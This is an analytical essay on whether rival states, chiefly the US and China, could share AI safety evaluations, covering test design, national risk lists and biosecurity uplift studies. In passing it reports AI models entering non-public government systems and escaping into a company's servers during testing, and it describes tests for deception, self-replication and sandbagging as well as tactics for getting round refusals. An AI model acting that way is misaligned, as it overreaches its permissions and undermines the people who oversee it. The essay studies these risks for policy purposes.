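# Joint AI Safety Tests Between Rival States: What Can Be Shared and What Can Stay in Dispute

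## What a safety test is made of, and why rival states might share one

An AI safety test, or evaluation, is a procedure for finding out what an AI model can do, will do or will refuse to do. Governments use these tests to look for dangers, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Some also test models for answers they find politically unwelcome. The question is whether rival states, especially the United States and China, could share tests for the dangers while still disagreeing about political speech, the chip trade and who should lead in AI.

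The United States and China make the world's most powerful AI models, with China slightly behind, according to Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026). Their governments set up an official dialogue on AI in September 2026, and in November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing models before release. Neither government has published what that exchange would contain. A political dispute might ruin a shared test or barely affect it, depending on which part of the test is in dispute, so this section first describes the parts.

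### The parts of a test

Suppose a newspaper prints a cryptic crossword every Saturday and pays a cash prize to a reader who completes it. The editor worries that people will give the puzzle to an AI model, so the editor decides to test a model.

The editor begins by choosing a risk. AI could cause a newspaper many problems, but she focuses on the chance that a machine wins the prize. Next she chooses the construct, which is the specific ability or behaviour that the test will measure. Here it is the ability to solve cryptic clues that the model has never seen. A quiz on synonyms would be easier to write and would give a clear score, but it would have poor construct validity, meaning that it would measure something other than what the editor wants to know. A model could do well on synonyms and still fail at cryptic clues.

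The next part of a test is its items, the individual questions or tasks. The paper's crossword setter writes 200 new clues and locks them in a drawer. If the clues got out, a developer could train a model on them, and a high score would reflect memorization. Testers call questions kept secret for this reason "held-out items." A fixed set of items and a scoring rule together make a benchmark, which the editor can use to compare models.

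Elicitation is the effort a tester puts into bringing out everything the model can do. Typing each clue once into a chat window is weak elicitation. A determined cheat would give the model the number of letters, a dictionary to search and several attempts at each clue. If the editor does less than the cheat would, a low score reflects her prompts more than the model's ability. Weak elicitation only ever understates what a model can do, so it can make a capable model look harmless.

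A person or another AI model grades the test by comparing the answers with the key. The grader also has to decide whether to accept a right answer that is misspelled or has a nonsensical explanation. On a test of 200 clues, these decisions can move the score by several points.

Say the model gets 140 clues right, or 70%. Whether that is alarming depends on the threshold, the score at which the editor will treat the model as too dangerous to ignore. A prize puzzle has 28 clues, and the winner must solve all of them. If the clues were independent, a model with a 70% success rate would complete a puzzle about once in 22,000 tries (0.7 to the power of 28), while a model at 95% would complete nearly one in four. These figures are rough, because each solved answer in a real grid supplies letters for others. Still, a threshold of 70% would probably be too strict for this prize and one of 95% too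 lax. To judge that, the editor needed more than the score. She had to work back from the harm and decide how much cheating the paper could tolerate, and another editor with identical data might decide differently.

The last part is the consequence, which the score does not determine. The paper might drop the cash prize, move the contest into a supervised hall, or ask the developer to block live puzzles.

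A test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen has the same seven parts: risk, construct, items, elicitation, grading, threshold and consequence. Each part is harder, and the held-out items may be dangerous to show to anyone.

### Four kinds of test

What the editor ran is a capability test. It measures what a model can do when it tries and the tester prompts it well.

A safeguard test measures whether the model refuses or blocks harmful requests, including when users try to get round the refusal. Suppose the developer has trained the model to decline live prize puzzles. The tester first asks for the solution outright, then pretends that the puzzle is ten years old, then gives the clues one at a time, mixed with innocent questions. Testers need to keep capability and safeguard tests separate because a model can pass one and fail the other. If a model refuses during a capability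 test, the refusal can look like inability. A good safeguard result counts for less with an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, because a user with modest skill can retrain the model until it stops refusing.

In an uplift study, the editor recruits 200 readers, gives half of them the model and compares how many puzzles each group completes. This is slow and expensive, but it comes closest to measuring the harm itself. A model with a high score may help beginners a great deal but expert solvers not at all. It may also add little for anyone if the answers are already on a website that both groups can search.

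In a content test, by contrast, the tester scores answers on political or social topics against a view of what may or should be said. Imagine a crossword clue whose answer is the name of a disputed island, where one newspaper accepts only the name its own government uses. Any competent solver, in any country, can check whether an ordinary answer fits its clue, but for the island the answer key itself is in dispute.

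Of the other three kinds of test, capability tests and uplift studies mostly avoid this problem, at least at the point of scoring. Safeguard tests are more affected, because a refusal can only be scored against a list of what a model ought to refuse. American and Chinese officials may well agree on what that list should say about nerve agents but disagree sharply on what it should say about criticism of a head of state.

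### Three degrees of cooperation

"Joint testing" can mean several things, and the crossword helps to separate them. Picture two rival newspapers with the same worry.

The editors could exchange methods, telling each other how many attempts they allow and how they keep clues secret, and then each test in her own way. They could run the same test separately, each on her own premises, using agreed clues, prompts and a single marking scheme, and then compare results. Or they could write one test together, sitting down with both setters to decide what to measure, draft the clues and argue over the key.

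Exchanging methods requires the least of the two sides. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls such talks "parallel" discussions, which Brookings took up in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Each government would share how it views, evaluates and reduces particular risks, but neither would make its own testing depend on a concession from the other. If talks collapsed over tariffs, both would therefore still have a reason to keep testing. The drawback is that the two sides would have better tests of their own but no figures to compare.

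Running the same test separately produces comparable figures. The US and other members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which has ten governmental members and does not include China, have already tried joint exercises. Rival governments face a further difficulty because each has to take the other's word for what happened during testing. Writing one test together would make it harder for either side to dismiss a bad result as the other's propaganda, but each would see every item and learn what the other thinks is worth asking.

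The US can test Chinese models more easily than China can test American ones. Chinese developers publish many of their strongest models as open weights, so the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests American and Chinese models, can examine them without Beijing's permission. Most leading American models are closed, and *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (ABC News, 2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict access in China. If each side agreed to test only its own models and report the results, the US would therefore have a way to check China's reports that China would largely lack in return.

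### Why a state might want its rival to test well, and why it might refuse

States have reason to want their rivals to test well mainly because a model can cause harm outside the country that built it. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) made this argument just before the Beijing summit in May. By then, American models had found software security flaws that human experts had missed for decades, and Carnegie expected Chinese models to have comparable abilities soon. A number of American companies also use Chinese models, so gaps in Chinese testing can cause problems for them.

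Biological weapons are perhaps the least political reason for rival states to share a safety test. Neither government wants a terrorist group to build such a weapon with a chatbot's help. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* includes the judgement, probably correct, that this leaves "a small but genuine possibility" of early engagement.

AI accidents can also cross borders. During an internal training and evaluation exercise in June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). OpenAI reported no evidence that patient records were accessed. If the system had belonged to a Chinese ministry, officials there would have had to work out quickly whether it was an accident or an attack. Christopher LaRoche,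 whom EconoTimes cites, argues that Washington and Beijing have no shared criteria for when an incident deserves a warning or shared idea of how to respond. Tests written to a common plan would give the two sides some common terms for what a model can do, though they would not supply those criteria.

Another reason to share a test is the race between the two countries. Donald Trump has argued that stricter regulation could let China overtake the US. That argument rests partly on the belief that Chinese laboratories would not slow down to match. Evidence that those laboratories face equally demanding tests would weaken it, and Chinese officials could use evidence about American laboratories in the same way at home. It is hard to say how much difference this would make, and test results would not address Trump's other claim, that the nation that leads in AI "wins".

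The reasons for refusing are at least as concrete. Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026) reports that former US officials have defended the talks because they give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That gives Chinese officials a reason not to take part. American officials have a similar fear about what China could learn. On 8 September 2026, three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to copy the abilities of American models by harvesting their output, a practice known as distillation. China called the accusation groundless. Detailed test records also contain model output, sometimes a lot of it, so an American negotiator would have to explain how handing them over differed from letting Chinese firms harvest that output.

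China also fears losing ground. Lim and Kok write that Beijing objects to measures that could stop it from catching up. A common threshold with a compulsory pause attached could easily be one. In a September essay calling for a slowdown on safety grounds, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that pacing AI development globally would need China's cooperation, but also that the US should keep its restrictions on chip sales to China. The state-run newspaper Global Times called this a "Cold War playbook". Whether or not that label is fair, it is easy to see why Beijing would be reluctant to cooperate on a slowdown while the US restricted its access to chips.

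These objections apply to different parts of a test. Worries about spying and copying concern the items and the records of what a model wrote. The worry about being held back concerns the threshold and the consequence. Neither applies much to, say, a rule on how many attempts a model should get at each question. This may be why, according to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, said cooperation might start with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, though he too warned that distrust could get in the way.

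Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University is more hopeful about a related idea, a channel for rival states to warn each other of AI incidents. Lim and Kok quote him as saying that this doesn't require trust, only an admission that both sides are vulnerable. His reasoning applies only partly to shared tests. A shared test reveals how a government looks for danger, and reveals it before anything has gone wrong, whereas a warning reveals a single accident after it has happened.

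### American and Chinese talks on AI, 2024 to 2026

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The talks produced no joint statement, project or rules, partly because competition had already made the subject sensitive, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Later that year, in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on a statement that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons.

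Trump and Xi discussed the subject again in Beijing in May 2026, and agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments, according to Zhu's *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (2026). Lim and Kok write that the dialogue was discussed in May but not formalised. The two accounts can both be true if the leaders agreed to the dialogue without settling its date or format.

Finance and trade officials have been in charge of the AI dialogue between the US and China. Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. He said afterwards that the two countries now had a dialogue, and that the US had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. The talks left out export controls on chips, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). China's commerce ministry described the first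 AI dialogue as part of the latest round of trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. It ended without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy observed in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (2026), but each government published a list of what it thought the two had settled. Xinhua carried the Chinese list as *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). One of its eight points covers AI and includes a dialogue on risks and benefits, a further exchange in November and a channel for AI incidents. The White House wording, which ChinaTechNews set beside the Chinese text in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is almost the same but uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for the technology,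 throughout. Neither passage mentions testing. A few days later a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson welcomed further exchanges with the US but said the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

Testing was first mentioned publicly on 10 November, when Bessent said in a speech in New York that he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". But in the same speech, reported in the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he spoke of the incident channel as something the two sides had agreed. China's public summary of the dialogue did not list checks before release, as EconoTimes pointed out a week later.

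Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington had tightened its chip controls. Trump said that they favoured minimum guardrails for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, Bessent said in an interview that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He also talked about chips and trade, but the report includes no comment from him on the exchange of testing practices that he had expected ten days earlier. Neither side had explained by 28 November how the military understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military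 AI* (2026).

The US government has publicly raised an exchange of methods, the loosest of the three degrees of cooperation, but the Chinese government has not publicly confirmed it. As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that either government has proposed running the same test separately, let alone writing one together. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

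## Choosing the risks: where American and Chinese lists agree

If American and Chinese officials wrote a test together, they would first have to choose a risk. Existing lists from both countries repeatedly include biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that escape human control. But government bodies, institutes and laboratories drew up these lists for different purposes, and some entries that look alike in English refer to different things.

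### One Chinese word for safety and security

English speakers usually say "safety" for protection against accidents and "security" for protection against attackers. Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both. The word also appears in the Chinese terms for national security and for "content security", meaning control of prohibited material. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI governance from the state-linked China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, uses *anquan* for AI safety, network security and data security. Jeffrey Ding, who translates Chinese writing on AI in his newsletter ChinAI, translates the word as "safety/security", as in *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. A Chinese "AI safety benchmark" may therefore cover data leaks, hacking and pornography, which could surprise an American negotiator expecting a test of dangerous capabilities.

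*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) measured which words occur near each other in American, European and Chinese policy texts. On a scale where 1 would mean that two words always occur together, "robustness" scored 0.38 for closeness to "safety" in the American texts, and "security" scored only 0.15. Safety in these texts is mostly an engineering matter of how well a product works under stress. The Trump administration has largely avoided the word "safety". The US AI Safety Institute became CAISI in June 2025, and its name on its website is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

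### What the Chinese lists contain

The broadest Chinese list is the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, released in September 2025 by a national standards committee, TC260, and China's computer emergency response centre. Both work under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's most powerful internet and AI regulator. The framework is not binding, but in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) expect Chinese agencies to turn it into binding standards much faster than American agencies would with similar guidance.

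China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 covers nearly thirty risks in three classes. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* gives examples of each. Inherent risks come from the technology itself, such as biased training data. Application risks arise when people use it, and include deepfakes and help with nuclear or biochemical weapons. Derivative risks are the wider effects on society, such as lost jobs, rising electricity use, and an AI that becomes self-aware and escapes human control. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* explains that regulators are to grade each risk on five levels, from low to extremely serious, based on how intelligent the system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it.

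The passage on weapons was a real change, because in 2024 TC260 had added chemical and biological weapons to a draft standard and then removed them. But a list of nearly thirty risks gives little idea of which matter most to the government. So far, China has written its binding AI rules mainly to control politically sensitive content, and Sheehan and Singer doubt that this will change.

TC260 published version 3.0 of the framework on 14 September 2026. According to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), the new version keeps the three classes and adds a scheme for AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Version 2.0 is therefore still a fair guide to how Chinese officials sort risks.

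A list much closer to American practice comes from a laboratory in Shanghai. For the Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), researchers tested 18 models: nine American, eight Chinese and one French. They covered seven areas:

- cyber offence
- biological and chemical risks
- persuasion and manipulation
- strategic deception and scheming
- uncontrolled AI research and development
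- self-replication, in which a model copies itself to other machines
- collusion between AI agents

Political content is not among them. For each area, the researchers looked at where a model might operate, who might cause harm with it and what it would enable them to do. From this they drew a red line for intolerable outcomes and a yellow line for early warnings. A model below both lines is in the green zone and suitable for routine release. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model is in the red zone, its developer should suspend work on it or withdraw it.

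In July 2025, no model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyber offence or uncontrolled research. On self-replication and deception, most models were green, but some reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were yellow. Most models were yellow on persuasion because they changed people's opinions. On biological and chemical risks, the researchers could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone, and wrote that they would need more detailed work to say more. They did not assign a zone for collusion.

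They used Inspect, a free testing tool built by the British government's AI institute, for some of their measurements of general ability. This is a small but useful sign that laboratories in rival countries can already work with the same testing tools. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites a judgement that the Shanghai tests show "closer convergence" with American and British ones. It also found that Chinese AI companies knew of tests for dangerous capabilities but had not yet adopted them systematically.

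In a later edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, published in February 2026, Liu, Yu and colleagues tested 13 newer models, eight of them Chinese. They updated five of the areas, but not biology and chemistry or collusion. On deception, they found that a model can become dishonest across unrelated subjects when only 1–5% of its training data is flawed. On cyber offence, they found that models solved easy and medium challenges but failed those that needed long planning. The choice of areas has lasted better than the results. The cyber finding was out of date by April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it kept from general use because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

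CAICT's evaluations are much more mixed. For 2026, it invited Chinese companies to register for tests in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publish results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. The five categories cover models, the platforms developers build them on, applications such as AI smartphones, AI as a security tool, and infrastructure. An American official would probably regard much of this as ordinary IT security.

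In July 2025 CAICT rated 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai). It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one in a still lower class it calls controllable. CAICT and the company Ant Group also examined the reasoning that DeepSeek's R1 model writes out before it answers. They found 6% of it touched on sensitive categories, and called this a new type of content security risk.

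CAICT's first benchmark, in April 2024, included subjects such as "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity", which are close to what American researchers mean by loss of control. A year later, ChinAI's *Abandoned?* reported that the latest update dealt only with hallucination, or models making things up. Ding has since written that he had missed CAICT's detailed tests of coding models and was wrong to think the benchmark had shrunk. CAICT also keeps most scores anonymous, so foreign testers would struggle to check them.

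The newest Chinese list is still being developed. A research centre under the industry ministry began recruiting companies and experts in 2026 to build a benchmark with six dimensions: content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. The South China Morning Post reported that it is meant to cover 31 risks. Some of these may concern weapons or loss of control, but none of the six dimensions is devoted to either.

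### What the American lists contain

The main official American list is much shorter. CAISI is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, a page from its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI also looks for backdoors and "malign foreign influence" in the AI systems of "adversaries". Backdoors are hidden features that let an outsider take control of a system or make it misbehave. The same page gives CAISI the job of ensuring American dominance of international standards, which makes it awkward to write one with China.

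In practice, cyber risk comes first. Cybersecurity Dive reported that CAISI has agreed with Google, Microsoft and xAI to test their models for cyber risk before release. CAISI has also assessed Chinese open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. NIST is inviting comments until February 2027 on draft guidance for uplift studies.

In June 2026, a presidential executive order and memorandum slightly widened the official list. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) summarises the concerns they address as cybersecurity, critical infrastructure, national security, military applications and the malicious use of advanced AI. The order also calls for a classified process to measure how good AI models are at cyber operations.

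CAISI's mandate does not name loss of human control, but the risk is more prominent in the safety policies of American companies, which test for signs of it. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that Americans discussed it far more than the Chinese did in 2024. Chinese officials have since moved it up their list. An appendix to Framework 2.0 begins with it, and Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai laboratory, described keeping technology under human control as the framework's core objective, according to China Daily. Both countries still list the risk, though the Chinese government has taken it up itself, while in the US mostly companies have.

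### Where the lists meet

The nearest thing to a shared list is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review by an international group of experts. It sorts risks into malicious use, system malfunctions and systemic risks. Xiao, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, suggests organising the US-China dialogue in the same way. But Xiao limits malicious use to "misuse by nonstate actors", which covers terrorists and criminals but not governments. That would make this category much easier for two governments to accept.

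| Risk | Chinese lists | American lists | How they compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | In Framework 2.0, with nuclear weapons and missiles; tested in Shanghai | In CAISI's mandate | On both sides, but some Chinese tests look for forbidden text and American ones for practical help |
| Cyberattack | Tested in Shanghai; malware named in a TC260 standard | CAISI's most active subject; classified tests ordered in June 2026 | On both sides, with similar methods |
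| Loss of human control | Prominent in Framework 2.0; tested in Shanghai | In company policies, not in CAISI's mandate | On both sides, but the Chinese term is broader |
| Hidden backdoors | A national database has flagged an American model | CAISI tests Chinese models | On both sides, each about the other |
| Harmful political influence | "Content security" rules | "Malign foreign influence" in rivals' AI | Similar worry, different meaning |
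| Persuasion and manipulation | Tested in Shanghai | In some company policies, not in CAISI's mandate | Partial match |
| Deepfakes | In Framework 2.0 | FBI warnings, not in CAISI's mandate | Partial match |
| Unreliable answers | CAICT's hallucination tests | In NIST's general guidance on AI risk | On both sides, mostly a matter of product quality |
| Jobs and education | In Framework 2.0 | Not in CAISI's mandate | Mainly Chinese |

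Siddiqui and colleagues made the most systematic comparison, going line by line through 30 Chinese and 14 American documents and grading the overlap on each risk. Overlap was strong on only two risks, poor reliability and a lack of openness towards users. It was moderate on dangerous capabilities and weak on privacy. However, the documents date from April 2024 or earlier, and much of the American evidence came from a Biden executive order that Trump has since rescinded. Dangerous capabilities would probably score higher today, because Chinese lists have expanded to include them and CAISI has narrowed its work almost entirely to them.

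A single entry on a risk list, such as chemical weapons, can cover two different tests. Siddiqui and colleagues found that CAICT had filed hazardous chemicals under content security, alongside gambling and pornography. (CAICT later renamed the category.) A tester who treats chemicals as forbidden content checks whether the model produces forbidden text. The Biden order focused on how much a model adds to what someone could already do with the internet. The same model could get opposite results on the two tests. It might fail the content test by repeating facts from a school textbook, or pass it while helping someone fix a failed reaction in language that no filter would catch.

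"Loss of control" has a similar problem. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition in Chinese writing on AI, so it proposed one. An AI is out of control if it fails to operate as humans intended, or if humans cannot effectively oversee it and intervene. The first condition is broad enough to include a customer service chatbot that gives refunds by mistake. Under the same heading, the glossary includes a passage from Framework 2.0 on losing control of *knowledge* about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, which an American tester would call misuse. Two delegations could therefore agree to test for loss of control but have quite different tests in mind.

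They could avoid this by naming behaviours, such as a model copying itself to another machine without permission or deliberately doing badly on a test. Specialists agree on a lot at that level of detail. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adopts red lines for cyber offence, biological threats, large-scale persuasion and loss of control. The list comes from Concordia AI, a Chinese-led safety organisation, and Z.ai, whose models CAISI has been testing, but an American laboratory could have written much the same one.

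### Three criteria for a shareable risk

Some risks that appear on both lists, such as backdoors, are still poor subjects for a shared test. A risk is a better candidate if its harm crosses borders, testers can recognise that harm without accepting either state's political values, and neither state gains if it goes unmeasured.

A state's main reason for wanting a rival to test its AI models well is that those models can contribute to harm abroad. A chemical attack may affect only one city, but the attacker may have had help from a model developed on the other side of the world.

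If both states recognize the same risks, they can agree on how to score the tests. For example, whether a program has broken into a server does not depend on anyone's view of the Communist Party or the US Constitution.

The criterion about gain guards against bad faith. A government that benefits from ignorance about a risk can agree to a test and then help write a weak one, with vague questions and poor elicitation.

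Xiao's article contains an objection to the border criterion. It describes systemic risks, such as the effects of AI on children, jobs and education, as perhaps the least politically sensitive, and so the easiest place for the two governments to show goodwill. The article may well be right about goodwill, but if China tests a homework tutor badly, few American children will be harmed, so the two governments can swap findings on such subjects without a common test. Agreement there would also not show that they could manage a common test on something dangerous.

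Biological weapons meet all three criteria most clearly. A pandemic would cross borders, both governments would recognise a usable recipe for a pathogen as dangerous, and neither wants terrorists to have one.

Loss of control is also suitable for joint testing, provided that the test measures concrete behaviour. Xiao describes an incident in 2026 in which an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped during testing into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An open Chinese model from Z.ai helped to contain it. Political values matter when testers ask *whose* control a model has escaped. Sheehan and Singer observe that for Chinese leaders, escape from human control also means escape from the party's control. If a model refused an official's instruction to identify the author of an anonymous complaint, one government might score that as loss of control and the other as good behaviour.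 The two governments would not be divided over whether the model had copied itself to a second server.

### Hard cases

#### Cyber offence

Cyberattacks can easily cause harm across borders, and testers can recognise that harm. In a common type of test, called capture the flag, the model passes if it breaks into a computer and finds a hidden piece of text, and fails otherwise. The Shanghai researchers also used tests of this kind.

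Both governments hack, so each has some interest in keeping its rival's defenders ignorant of what AI can do. The American decision to classify its cyber benchmarks suggests that Washington wants to measure these capabilities without sharing the results. A shared test would have to be narrower than "cyber offence". It could measure whether a publicly available model helps an unskilled criminal attack a hospital, for instance, using only software flaws that are already public and fixed. This is compatible with Xiao's proposal for a list of critical infrastructure that both sides would treat as protected. Even this narrow test would reveal some sensitive information, because a model that is good at exploiting old flaws is probably good at exploiting new ones. But each government could learn most of that anyway by running the public model itself.

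#### Deepfakes

Deepfakes are easier to handle if negotiators separate fraud from politics. Since April 2025, the FBI has recorded criminals using AI-generated voices to impersonate senior American officials and gain access to people's accounts or money. Chinese police would also recognise that as fraud. Before Ireland's 2025 presidential election, a fake video announced that the candidate Catherine Connolly had withdrawn. The World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation, uses the video as an example of a risk to reliable information. Although that case is political, whether she had withdrawn was a simple question of fact.

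But one government may tolerate a satirical video of a head of state while the other may not. A shared test could leave out satire and check only whether a model will clone a named person's voice without consent, or whether its output is labeled as AI-generated. Tse and colleagues point out that with open-weight models, labels are as easy to remove as other safeguards.

#### Disinformation

Disinformation is a poor choice for joint tests. CAISI looks for foreign influence in Chinese models, while Chinese regulators worry about algorithms that can mobilise the public or sway opinion. Each government would count as disinformation some statements that the other considers true. States also run influence campaigns of their own, so they may benefit from disinformation.

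The Shanghai researchers measured persuasion by how far a conversation with a model shifted opinions. Testers could do this with a minor local question, such as whether a town should build a swimming pool, without having to decide which side was right. That would deal with recognition but not gain, because a government that hopes to use persuasive AI abroad would still prefer its rival not to know how well it works.

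#### Backdoors

Each state worries that the other's models contain backdoors. CAISI looks for them in Chinese models. Xiao reports that China's national vulnerability database identified what it called a backdoor vulnerability in Anthropic's Claude, and that Alibaba then banned the model internally. The harm crosses borders, and engineers in both countries could agree on what counts as a backdoor. But a state that had planted one, or wanted to keep the option of doing so, would gain if its rival's tests missed it, and the rival would know this, so each government will probably keep looking for backdoors alone.

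## Tests for biological misuse and the disputes inside them

Biological weapons are the strongest candidate for a shared test. During Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American security organisation, argued in *Trump-Xi Summit* that the two presidents should start work on AI and bioweapons at once if the AI companies' reports were correct. American and Chinese officials could accept that and still disagree about how to test for the danger.

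Testers mainly use expert-knowledge questions, uplift studies and refusal tests. The same model can look alarming on one and harmless on another.

### Expert-knowledge questions

A knowledge test measures whether a model can answer questions that require specialist knowledge, especially of how to work out why an experiment has failed. If the subject were baking, a question might describe a loaf that collapsed in the oven and list seven statements about the cause, three of them true. The model would score zero unless it selected exactly those three. Guessing rarely works, because seven statements allow 128 selections and ten allow 1,024.

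Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) contains the widest recent comparison. Reflection, an American company, tested its own model, Beam, against 12 other open-weight models, eight of them Chinese. It used four knowledge tests and asked each model every question three times. The human scores in the table are approximate, and most come from SecureBio, an American biosecurity organisation.

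| Test | Subject | Questions | Human experts | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Routine laboratory work | 200 | 33% | Kimi K3 (Chinese), 59.3% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Practical virology | 107 | 21.1% | GLM-5.2 (Chinese), 56.4% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Laboratory work with dangerous pathogens | 100 | 31% | Beam (American), 61% |
| World-Class Biology | Interpreting research, with written answers | 96 | 14% | Kimi K3 (Chinese), 47.9% |

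On the pathogen test, even the weakest of the 13 models scored 48.3%, far above the experts. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had already beaten 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an American group that tests AI models.

A Chinese-led tester has reached a similar conclusion about a Chinese model. DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) but had no say over its findings. Concordia found that the model beat human experts on some biology tests and might help untrained people with certain laboratory problems. It also found that the model's dangerous capabilities were still below those of the best open and closed models.

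Most arguments about grading a knowledge test are technical. Some models in Reflection's tests copied a stray dollar sign from the instructions into their answers. The software would have treated those answers as missing, so Reflection removed the sign before scoring. On the three multiple-choice tests, a refusal counts as a wrong answer. Reflection could separate refusals from wrong answers on the written test, where Beam declined 4.9% of the questions. Beam's accuracy was 37.9% with refusals counted as wrong and 39.8% with them excluded.

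A jury of three AI models, two Chinese and one American, graded the written answers by majority vote, so the Chinese models could outvote the American one. All three were also among the 13 models under test, so each helped grade its own answers. A joint test would need a better grading rule, but engineers could devise one without involving diplomats.

Some newer tests give the model software tools and a task. In one of Reflection's tests, the model had to produce a DNA design, and a program checked whether it met four technical conditions. Eleven of the 13 models solved each of the ten problems at least once in three tries, but nobody tested the designs in a laboratory.

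That is also the main weakness of the question-and-answer tests. They measure a model's knowledge, which a person may still be unable to use, just as someone can read a perfect explanation of why loaves collapse and still bake another bad one.

### Uplift studies

Researchers run uplift studies to find out whether a model's knowledge helps anyone. The two most informative, both from February 2026, seem at first to contradict each other.

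Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, studied 57 beginners working entirely on computers. The beginners attempted eight sets of biology tasks, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Those with access to AI models had 4.16 times the odds of a correct answer of those with only the internet, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. In plainer terms, average accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%. On the pathogen test it rose from 10.4% to 41.3%, above the experts' 31%. (The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could look things up, but could not ask colleagues or an AI.)

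The models often scored higher alone than beginners did when using them. On molecular biology, the best model working alone scored 49.2%, while beginners with AI averaged 25.3%. Most of the task sets were knowledge tests like those above, so Zhang and colleagues were partly measuring how willing people were to copy a model's answers. AI gave no advantage on one long virology task. Both groups had received the key scientific paper for that task, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that AI helped less because nobody had to search for the paper.

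Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested the question in a real laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to a group with AI or a group with only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked in four-hour sessions, without a teacher, on tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus. The companies' safety filters were off, so refusals by those filters cannot explain the results.

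Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). AI users succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They also tended to get further through the tasks they failed to finish. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

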